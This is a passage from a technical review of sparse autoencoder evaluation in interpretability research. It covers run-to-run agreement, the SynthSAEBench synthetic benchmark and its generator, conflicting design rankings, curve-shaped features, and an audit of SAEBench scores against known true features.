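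Suppose instead that each feature occurs alone with probability 0.2, and both occur together with probability 0.3 as before. Two dictionaries are now equally good, one containing f₁ and the other f₂. Two runs that found different dictionaries would have a pairwise MCC of 0.81. Their agreement is lower than before because the data are now symmetric, even though each dictionary's MCC with the truth is slightly higher, at 0.91.

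### Ranking disentangled models by agreement

Agreement has had some success in research on disentangled representations. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, used it to rank variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few coordinates and rebuild the data from them. Their method works as follows:

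1. Train many models with each setting of the training parameters, using different seeds.
2. Compare each model with others that have the same setting. A comparison scores highly if each informative coordinate in one model corresponds to exactly one in the other.
3. Give each model the median of its comparison scores.

They tested the method on 3,600 models trained on two data sets with known factors. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with those from four scores that use the factor labels. Those scores had an average correlation of only 0.67 with one another. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means that agreement and a label-based score put two random models in the same order about 69% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful for ranking models, but it makes many errors when two models are close.

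*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) identifies two assumptions behind the method, that disentangled models resemble one another and that entangled ones differ. Duan and colleagues could justify the first with a theory of how variational autoencoders settle on their coordinates, but warned that it might not hold for other kinds of model. The second is doubtful for SAEs, because a low L0 or a hierarchy of features can make every run learn the same mixture.

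Duan and colleagues also acknowledged that their score cannot detect a single good model among bad ones, and that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than models that learn them all. The same bias could favour an SAE that learns only common features over one that also tries to learn rare ones.

### Agreement on a wrong dictionary and disagreement between correct ones

The simplest way to get perfect agreement between runs is to remove the source of variation. If two SAEs have decoders frozen at the same random directions, their pairwise MCC is 1, although neither dictionary has learned anything. *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, by von Luxburg and Ben-David, similarly warns that an algorithm which always returns the same clustering is very stable. The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues would agree only at chance level if each run drew its own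 random directions.

A milder version of this problem can occur by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of those models probably depended on the shared seed. Runs can also share the order of their training data, as they did in the studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes latents easier to match. The figures from all three studies measure robustness to the starting weights, not to a new sample of text.

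Agreement between runs can also be low when every learned feature is correct. Suppose a model has 1,000 nearly perpendicular features, and each SAE's 100 latents exactly match a random 100 of them. Each SAE's MCC with the true features is 1, but two runs share only about 10 features on average, so their pairwise MCC is only slightly above 0.1.

Some unmatched latents in language models may be real features of this kind. One SAE trained by Paulo and Belrose had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent's description predicted well when it fired, with a score of 0.87, but its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. But a good description is weak evidence that a latent is a real feature, since latents from random transformers can have good descriptions too.

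Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation for many unmatched latents. They found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In this case, low agreement correctly shows that the individual directions are unreliable, but it does not show that the runs found a similar subspace.

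### Using agreement on a language model

Low agreement can rule out good recovery if the true dictionary has the same width as the SAEs. If every latent in both runs had a similarity of at least 0.95 with its true feature, matched latents would have a similarity of at least 0.80 with each other. A pairwise MCC below 0.80 would therefore show that at least one run had a latent below 0.95. If the SAEs are narrower than the true dictionary, low agreement may only mean that the runs learned different features.

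High agreement is more useful for judging individual latents than for ranking whole dictionaries. A latent that reappears in 95 other runs is not an accident of one seed, though it may still be a compound or an absorbed feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents on GPT-2 carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents also fire together, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the agreement extends beyond their directions.

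Agreement also passed a control that autointerp had failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had high autointerp scores. Agreement can also keep rising after other scores have levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, while loss recovered and probing accuracy were already close to their final values at 5 million.

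Researchers can estimate which latents would reappear in a second SAE without training one. Lim and colleagues predicted this fairly well from six statistics of a single run. The best predictor was the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, latents in crowded regions reappeared more often. The label-free score of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treats overlap between directions as a sign of mixing, so the two measures would disagree about the quality of a latent in a crowded region. The results are still compatible, because the score averages over all pairs of latents, not just near neighbours.

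Two latents with matching directions may not do the same thing in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

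## Synthetic benchmarks with known features

Most experiments with known features have been small. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues had five features, and those in *Sparse but Wrong* had five and fifty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all work on SAE design includes an experiment of this kind, but each paper uses its own data, so readers cannot compare the results. The data also tend to isolate one difficulty, such as correlation or hierarchy, whereas a language model probably presents several at once. Korznikov and colleagues used as many as 3,200 features, but these fired independently of one another.

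SynthSAEBench is an attempt at a common standard. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions and combines overlapping directions, correlated firing, hierarchies and unequal firing rates. Training one SAE on the recommended 200 million activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, so it is practical for researchers to repeat their runs. They can also change one setting of the generator at a time and see which SAEs perform worse.

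### How the generator makes an activation

1. *Directions.* Each feature gets a random direction of length 1, and a short optimisation then reduces the overlaps. On average, a feature's most similar neighbour still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.
2. *Firing rates.* The rates fall with a feature's rank, from 40% of activations for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
3. *Correlated firing.* For each activation, every feature i draws a normally distributed number gᵢ. The feature fires if gᵢ exceeds a threshold, which is set so that this happens with the right probability. The numbers are correlated because they all depend partly on 25 shared random factors.
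4. *Trees.* The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child that fires without its parent is switched off, and if several siblings fire, only one of them, picked at random, stays on.
5. *Magnitudes.* Each firing feature draws a strength from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5. A child's strength is then multiplied by its parent's strength divided by the parent's average, so a strong *dog* goes with a strong *labrador*.
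6. *Sum.* The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset.

The tree rules would make child features fire less often than intended, so the generator raises their firing probabilities beforehand. On average, 34 features are active at once.

Consider four features in three dimensions. *Animal* is the parent of *dog* and *cat*, and *French* is independent of all of them.

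| Feature | Direction | Intended rate | Raised probability | Threshold | Draw | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (1, 0, 0) | 20% | 20% | 0.84 | 1.10 | 6 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | 10% | 62.5% | −0.32 | 0.40 | 4 × 6/5 = 4.8 |
| Cat | (0, 0, 1) | 5% | 37.5% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0 |
| French | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 10% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.50 | 5 |

All four draws exceed their thresholds. *Dog* and *cat* are siblings, so only one can stay, and here the random choice falls on *dog*. *Animal* has drawn a strength of 6 against an average of 5, which raises *dog* from 4 to 4.8. Without an offset, the activation is

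6·(1, 0, 0) + 4.8·(0, 1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (9, 4.8, 4).

The raised probabilities work well but not perfectly: over many activations, *dog* would fire 10.2% of the time and *cat* 5.2%.

An SAE receives only the three numbers 9, 4.8 and 4. Projecting them onto the *cat* direction gives 4, although *cat* is absent, because *French* overlaps with *cat*. The activation also has a second exact three-latent code: 9 of *animal*, 4.8 of *dog* and 4 of *cat*. Such coincidences almost never occur in 768 dimensions, where random directions satisfy Hillar and Sommer's independence condition for up to 384 active features.

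Interference is also milder in SynthSAEBench than in this example, which makes the benchmark easier in this respect, although it is larger. Its activations have an average length of 28, so the projection onto an absent feature's direction is typically about 28/√768 ≈ 1, positive or negative, while a feature that is present contributes 4 or 5. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, a typical feature had a strength of 1 against interference of about 0.5.

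### Scoring directions and firing separately

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features. The MCC then averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so it does not penalise an SAE for missing the features it has too few latents to represent. A dictionary of random directions would have an MCC of about 0.15.

The generator also records which features fired on each activation, and this makes it possible to score the encoder as well as the directions. Each latent is paired with the true feature whose direction is most similar. Its precision is the share of its firings in which that feature is present, its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires, and

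F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a feature occurs 100 times and its latent fires 120 times, 90 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over latents.

This pairing allows latents to share a feature, so an SAE whose 4,096 latents all detect the same feature perfectly would have an F1 of 1. The benchmark therefore also reports uniqueness, the number of different features paired with latents divided by the number of latents. That SAE would have a uniqueness of 1/4,096.

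MCC and F1 can favour different L0s. In 35 SAEs trained on this benchmark, Chanin found that MCC stayed high as L0 rose, while F1 declined past a clear optimum for most designs. F1 declines partly because a high L0 forces latents to fire falsely. An average of 34 features are active, so at an L0 of 45, at least 11 of the 45 firings must be false on average if every latent stands for a different feature. Precision pooled over all latents then cannot exceed 34/45, or 0.76, and the true limit is lower because some of the 34 features have no latent. The false firings can still be weak enough to leave the latents' directions almost unchanged. An L0 that is too low harms both measures, because latents miss occurrences of their features and their directions start to mix.

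MCC and F1 also moved in opposite directions when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the features more variable. MCC rose for every design because very strong firings make a direction stand out, while F1 fell because very weak firings disappear in the interference.

### Which SAEs recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five runs at each L0. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on every measure. SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly, so choosing a design by reconstruction would have selected one of the worst dictionaries.

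The Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their latents almost never fired. A modified training loss reduced this problem but did not remove it.

As a baseline, the researchers trained a supervised linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features. These classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to tell which features are present. But the comparison with 0.88 is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the classifiers were trained on labels and had a firing threshold tuned for each feature, while a latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds in the same way might close part of the gap.

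### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well without the features

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. At each of *k* steps, it projects the unexplained part of the activation onto its dictionary directions and adds the latent with the largest projection. To test how this affects recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed the same number of features in spaces of 1,536 down to 256 dimensions, where fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

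A dictionary with no true features shows how this can happen. Suppose its 4,096 directions are random and the encoder takes 25 steps. By a rough calculation, it would capture about 60% of an activation's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only a little over 10% in 1,536. With fewer dimensions, some random direction is more likely to lie close to the part of the activation not yet captured. The encoder can use these accidental overlaps to reduce the error, so reducing it depends less on learning the true directions.

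Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why simple encoders are so hard to beat. But this may not be true of every elaborate encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used their own synthetic data and replaced the SAE's encoder with an iterative solver, which searches for a good sparse code for each activation separately. The solver recovered the features almost perfectly when it was given the true dictionary, even for combinations that had never occurred in training. It did not match this with an SAE's dictionary, because the SAE's directions were substantially wrong.

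On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the solver with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs at probing on all eight datasets, so a more powerful encoder can help if the directions are good. Learning the directions seems to be the harder problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a classical dictionary-learning method did better than SAEs at small scale but also failed when there were many features.

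### The same benchmark with the opposite ranking

Korznikov and colleagues trained four ordinary designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between true features and their nearest latents.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
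| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka, the best design in the original results, comes last here, behind BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which it originally beat. TopK comes first, which does not contradict the original results because they did not include it.

Several differences between the experiments could be responsible. Nearest-latent similarity is more lenient than the MCC because one latent can be the nearest match for several features. The SAEs may also have had different widths. A perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents would score only about 0.35 if the average covers all 16,384 features, so the TopK figures imply either a wider dictionary or an average over fewer features. Korznikov and colleagues reused the training settings from their work on their own synthetic data, while Chanin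 and Garriga-Alonso adapted several settings to this benchmark, including the training loss for Matryoshka SAEs.

Shi and colleagues warn against comparing recovery figures that come from different generators, designs and matching rules. The reversal shows that using the same generator is not enough to make a comparison reliable. Known features can show which of two trained dictionaries is closer to the truth, but ranking their designs also requires training each one well.

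### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and SynthSAEBench makes this true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call it a controlled lower-bound test and argue that SAE designs that fail it "have little hope on real LLMs". No design recovers the features perfectly even on this benchmark, so they place the bottleneck in the SAEs and their training. The common explanation for SAE failures, that language models may not store features as directions, cannot account for these results.

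The inference requires real activations to be no easier than synthetic ones, which is doubtful in several respects, including how much features overlap. For N random directions in D dimensions, the similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is roughly √(2 ln N / D). (The paper prints this formula without the 2, which would give 0.11 for the benchmark instead of 0.15.) The researchers chose a level of overlap close to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But overlap depends far more on D than on N, so even trillions of features would overlap less than this in a large modern model.

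Real directions may also be easier to separate than synthetic ones. The generator picks directions at random, without regard to which features fire together, but training a language model could place features that often fire together at wider angles, which would reduce the interference that matters most.

The trees pose a more basic problem. According to Chanin, the 4,096 most common features, which are the ones a recommended SAE should learn, all belong to the trees. Only 128 of them are roots, so about 97% never fire without a parent. Peng and colleagues showed that fit and L0 do not determine the direction of such a feature, because a larger value of the parent latent can compensate for a change in it. This applies to most of the directions that the MCC checks, so a low MCC here may mean that the SAE found an equally good description, not that it failed. F1 is a fairer measure here because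 the change does not affect which latents fire.

This may also help to explain the success of Matryoshka SAEs, whose early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. If the child's latent comes later and the two directions are perpendicular, the parent latent alone reconstructs the input best at its true value, so inflating that value increases the error. The nested portions contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes are close to the number of features in the top one, two and three levels of the trees (128, 640 and 2,688). This match cannot fully explain the result, because Matryoshka SAEs also led when the trees were deeper and had only two children per feature. But all the reported variations kept the trees, and the lead might shrink without them.

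Relying on a synthetic benchmark also means assuming that its settings are realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are. They matched the length of the activations to a real model, Pythia-160M, but had to guess most of the rest.

Correlations outside the trees, for example, are weak. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the underlying normal variables of two features not linked by a tree typically have a correlation of about 0.05. If each feature fires on 10% of activations, both fire together on 1.15%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Many real concepts surely have much stronger associations, which would make the benchmark too easy in this respect.

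The narrow dictionaries are also a choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend them by arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, and they regard the resulting mixing as a problem for new designs to solve. The claim about latents may well be right, but it is an assumption, because the number of features in a language model is unknown. An SAE with more latents than features has different problems, such as feature splitting and duplicate latents, and the standard configuration reveals little about them.

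The researchers varied several settings, which makes sense given the results of the clustering experiments. The main pattern held when they changed the correlations, firing rates and tree depth. It held only partly when they made feature strengths highly variable, because the basic ReLU SAE then had the best MCC. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a language model.

### Do familiar patterns make the data realistic?

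Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer doubts about realism by listing patterns from language models that reappear in their results:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.
- SAE latents predict concepts less well than supervised probes.
- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

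They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to real SAEs. The agreement is encouraging, especially for Matching Pursuit, since nothing in the generator was designed to produce that result. Other items on the list are weaker evidence. Recall would rise with L0 in almost any data, because latents that fire more often miss fewer occurrences. Supervised probes should also win wherever labels are plentiful.

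This reasoning is also partly circular. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are good on language models comes from SAEBench's proxy scores, which themselves need validation. If the synthetic benchmark is credible because it agrees with those scores, that agreement cannot also be independent support for the scores.

At least one synthetic result does not seem to have carried over to a real model. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues where all features occurred at equal rates, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. But on Gemma-2-2B, partly random TopK SAEs scored about as close to fully trained ones as partly random SAEs of other designs did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. This evidence is indirect, since the scores used on Gemma could have missed a real advantage, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking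 on synthetic data will hold on real models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend the benchmark to complement tests on language models. They warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. Most of the objections don't apply when researchers use synthetic data only to diagnose failures. If an SAE fails, they can change one property of the data at a time until it succeeds, and so learn what caused the failure. Researchers could not have isolated the effect of overlap on Matching Pursuit in a language model.

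### Features that are not single directions

The remaining premise is that each feature is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that some are not. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for years on a spiral. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly, for instance from one day to the next, so the model seems to use the shape.

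A dictionary can represent a circle in more than one way. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two active at a time. Seven latents spaced evenly around the circle, one for each day of the week, explain about 94% of the variance with only one active, and twenty explain 99%. Bhalla and colleagues call the compact four-latent solution capture and the piecemeal ones tiling. Tiling gives a lower L0 and probably more readable latents, but it hides that the latents belong to a single feature.

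The MCC is of little use here because a circle has no single true direction. Any two perpendicular directions in its plane describe it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues instead measure how much of each shape's variance a small group of latents can reconstruct. The number of latents in the group equals the number of dimensions the shape occupies.

They also built a generator for such data. It places 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, six of each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments, and makes each activation by adding points from a few of them. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best with about four active latents (an L0 of four). At lower L0, unrelated latents each covered a fragment of a shape, and at higher L0, many redundant latents fired for every point. The researchers also trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, and these resembled the high-L0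 case because they used far more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues trained only TopK SAEs on the synthetic shapes, so their experiment does not rank designs. Such data could change a ranking, though. For example, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues proposed blocks of several directions, which recovered curved components far better than a TopK SAE did. Blocks would have no such advantage on SynthSAEBench, where every true feature has only one dimension. A design made for curved features could do badly on the benchmark and still be the better choice for a language model, so the lower-bound argument does not apply to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their generator, but note that evaluating SAEs on them is difficult.

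## How well existing scores track known quality

Researchers can use synthetic activations to test the scores as well as the SAEs. Since they know the true features, they can check whether a score ranks SAEs by closeness to those features, as Milligan did for clustering indices with planted groups. Chanin made this comparison in 2026 as part of an audit of SAEBench, which he had helped to write. The audit sets five requirements for a good score:

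1. It tracks the ground truth wherever someone knows it.
2. It rises as an SAE trains.
3. It stays nearly the same when someone repeats it on the same SAE with a different random seed.
4. It separates different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
5. It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

Chanin tested the scores by computing them repeatedly on one fixed SAE, tracking them while SAEs trained on a language model, and comparing them with known features.

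### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

The audit covers autointerp, RAVEL, sparse probing and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It also covers two scores that Karvonen and colleagues introduced to measure how cleanly a few latents isolate a concept.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. Suppose a researcher trains a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researcher then sets the *N* latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

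(accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The researcher trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions, and zeroes the *N* latents that matter most for one class. TPP is the accuracy lost by that class's classifier minus the average loss of the others. If zeroing the dentist latents costs the dentist classifier 0.20 and the other classifiers 0.03 on average, TPP for dentists is 0.17. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, but the text makes clear that higher is better.)

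Karvonen and colleagues zero the latents because a concept disappears completely only if the researcher has found every latent that represents it. The result depends on *N*, the number of latents zeroed, so the score's name includes it, as in "TPP top-50". Karvonen and colleagues base their main results on *N* = 20, while Chanin treats 10 as standard. Both also report results for *N* up to 500, which Karvonen and colleagues consider too many latents for a person to inspect.

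### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin measured noise by running every score five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Only the evaluation's random seed changed, so any variation came from the score.

The variation determines how far apart two SAEs must score before the difference means anything. If a score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. For normally distributed noise, chance alone produces a difference larger than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, only 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate *s* of σ. Chanin therefore replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the matching value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in *s*. The smallest reliable difference is then

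2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

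For TPP top-50, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083, almost as large as the mean score. If this SAE scores 0.094 and another scores 0.170, one run of each is not enough to conclude that the other is better, even though its score is 80% higher. An SAE would have to score 0.011 or less to count as reliably worse.

Most of the other scores are much more repeatable. But the 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent is half of the 0.07 by which a trained SAE beat the raw coordinates in the earlier comparison, so single runs can detect only large improvements. RAVEL's standard deviation of 0.001 is slightly deceptive, because its two components, cause and isolation, have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Their errors must almost cancel in the average, probably because a mask that copies more latent values changes both the targeted attribute and the others more often.

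Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the multiplier. By the audit's formula, it falls from 3.93 to about 2.3 with three runs and to 1.5 with five. (The audit gives 1.6 and 1.0, apparently because it omits a factor of √2.) The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin says the standard deviations vary up to about twofold across four SAEs, but his tables show more variation for some scores. For TPP top-50, the standard deviation ranges from 0.003 on a Llama SAE to 0.025 on a smaller Gemma one. Chanin recommends that anyone who needs a precise threshold measure the noise on their own SAE.

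### Scores during training

These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. Claiming that one *design* is better also requires accounting for differences between training runs, and a useful score must vary more with the design than with the training run.

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with *k* set to 50 or 100, and scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Scores for reconstruction, autointerp, RAVEL and both kinds of sparse probing improved. TPP and SCR scores fell for all four SAEs at top-50 and above. At top-10, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but TPP rose for all four SAEs.

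The fall in scores at top-500 shows only that *further* training lowers them, because the analysis leaves out the untrained SAEs. Chanin overstates the result by taking it to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which is clearly false. In a separate test on a Gemma Scope SAE, replacing the encoder with random weights reduced both top-10 scores to almost zero.

Even that is not conclusive evidence against TPP and SCR, because training can make a dictionary worse. *Sparse but Wrong* found signs of mixed latents in Gemma-2-2B SAEs when L0 was below about 200, and these four SAEs had an L0 of 50 or 100. TPP and SCR could in principle have detected a real decline that the other scores missed. Checking whether scores rise during training is therefore a less reliable test than checking whether they track known features.

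### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested portions each training step sampled, from one to four. He trained each variant three times and split the variance of every score by source: the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint.

In simulations of pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 measures exceeded this 20% threshold, counting each setting of a score separately: three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents still in use, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. The three reconstruction measures are nearly the same quantity, so the seven successes are not all independent. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the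 variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

The other measures may not all be flawed, because nobody knows whether the four variants differ in quality, and a valid score should not separate SAEs that are equally good. Measures that reliably separate the variants can also disagree about which is best. In all three training runs, explained variance ranked the variant with one sampled portion highest, while sae-probes with five latents ranked the variant with two portions highest.

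Chanin also measured how well the scores agreed with one another, using the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* items without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two scores rank four SAEs identically except that they swap the top two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

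The average correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar variants. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar variants. The low agreement could mean that the scores measure different things, or that they are noisy measures of the same quality. Either way, the choice between similar SAEs may depend on which score is used.

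### Correlation with the true features

For the validity test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with the recommended 4,096 latents, on the SynthSAEBench generator, using five designs at seven levels of L0. He then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing. Other tasks involve combinations of features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the lowercase.

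Some tasks are negative controls that use only features outside the 4,096 most common. An SAE of this width should have no latents for those features, so scores on these tasks should not depend on how well the SAE has learned the common ones.

The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the MCC across the 35 SAEs. "Few", "more" and "most" latents mean 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

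| Score and tasks | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rarer features | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Sparse probing, single rarer features (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rarer features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
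| SCR, common features | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation of 0.70. If the values are roughly normally distributed, it ranks two random SAEs from this group correctly about 75% of the time. It is less useful near the top of its range. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single common features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

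TPP top-10 was unrelated to the MCC on common features but correlated with it on the control tasks, the opposite of what a good score should do. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to some mixing of common and rarer features. TPP top-500 did track the MCC, even though that score fell during training on Gemma. The two tests are not directly comparable, since 500 latents are 12% of a synthetic dictionary but only 1.5% of the 32,768 latents in the Gemma SAEs.

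SCR's correlation changes sign as *N* grows, and at top-500 the dictionaries closer to the truth tend to score lower. This is possibly because only a few latents in a clean dictionary represent the spurious feature, so most of the 500 zeroed latents would represent something else, including features the classifier needs. SCR is also sensitive to the classifier's training settings. In one set of tasks, raising the training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation between SCR top-10 and the MCC from 0.79 to 0.54.

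### The oracle test

Chanin also scored an oracle dictionary made of the 4,096 most common true features and their exact activations. Its MCC and F1 are both 1, so no trained SAE can be closer to the truth. SCR top-10 still ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

This result is enough to reject SCR top-10 as a ranking of closeness to the true features on these data. Such a ranking should put the oracle first, or about level with the top scores. Noise could put the oracle slightly below a few others with close scores, so the size of the gap matters, but noise is unlikely to put it below 11. The width limit doesn't explain the result either, because every SCR task used features that the oracle contains. SCR might still measure how useful a dictionary is for removing a bias.

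Such a failure can have little effect on a correlation. If a score ranked the 35 trained SAEs perfectly but placed the oracle twelfth, the Spearman correlation over all 36 dictionaries would still be 0.98. In the audit, adding the oracle and three deliberately damaged SAEs changed the correlation between SCR top-10 and the MCC only from 0.65 to 0.64.

Ranking the oracle low counts against a score more than a high correlation counts in its favor. The correlation describes only an average tendency among the trained SAEs, none of which came close to the oracle. The tendency may also have an indirect cause. Sparse probing never uses the decoder, so it can track the MCC only because an ordinary SAE's encoder and decoder are trained together.

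Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. He also tested an SAE with a random encoder and the same L0.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
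| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and autointerp did not detect the shuffled decoder, while SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores dropped sharply. SCR and TPP can therefore detect severe damage, even though they rank intact dictionaries poorly. Like sparse probing and autointerp, the MCC would miss the shuffling, because it compares only directions.

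### Limits of the validity test

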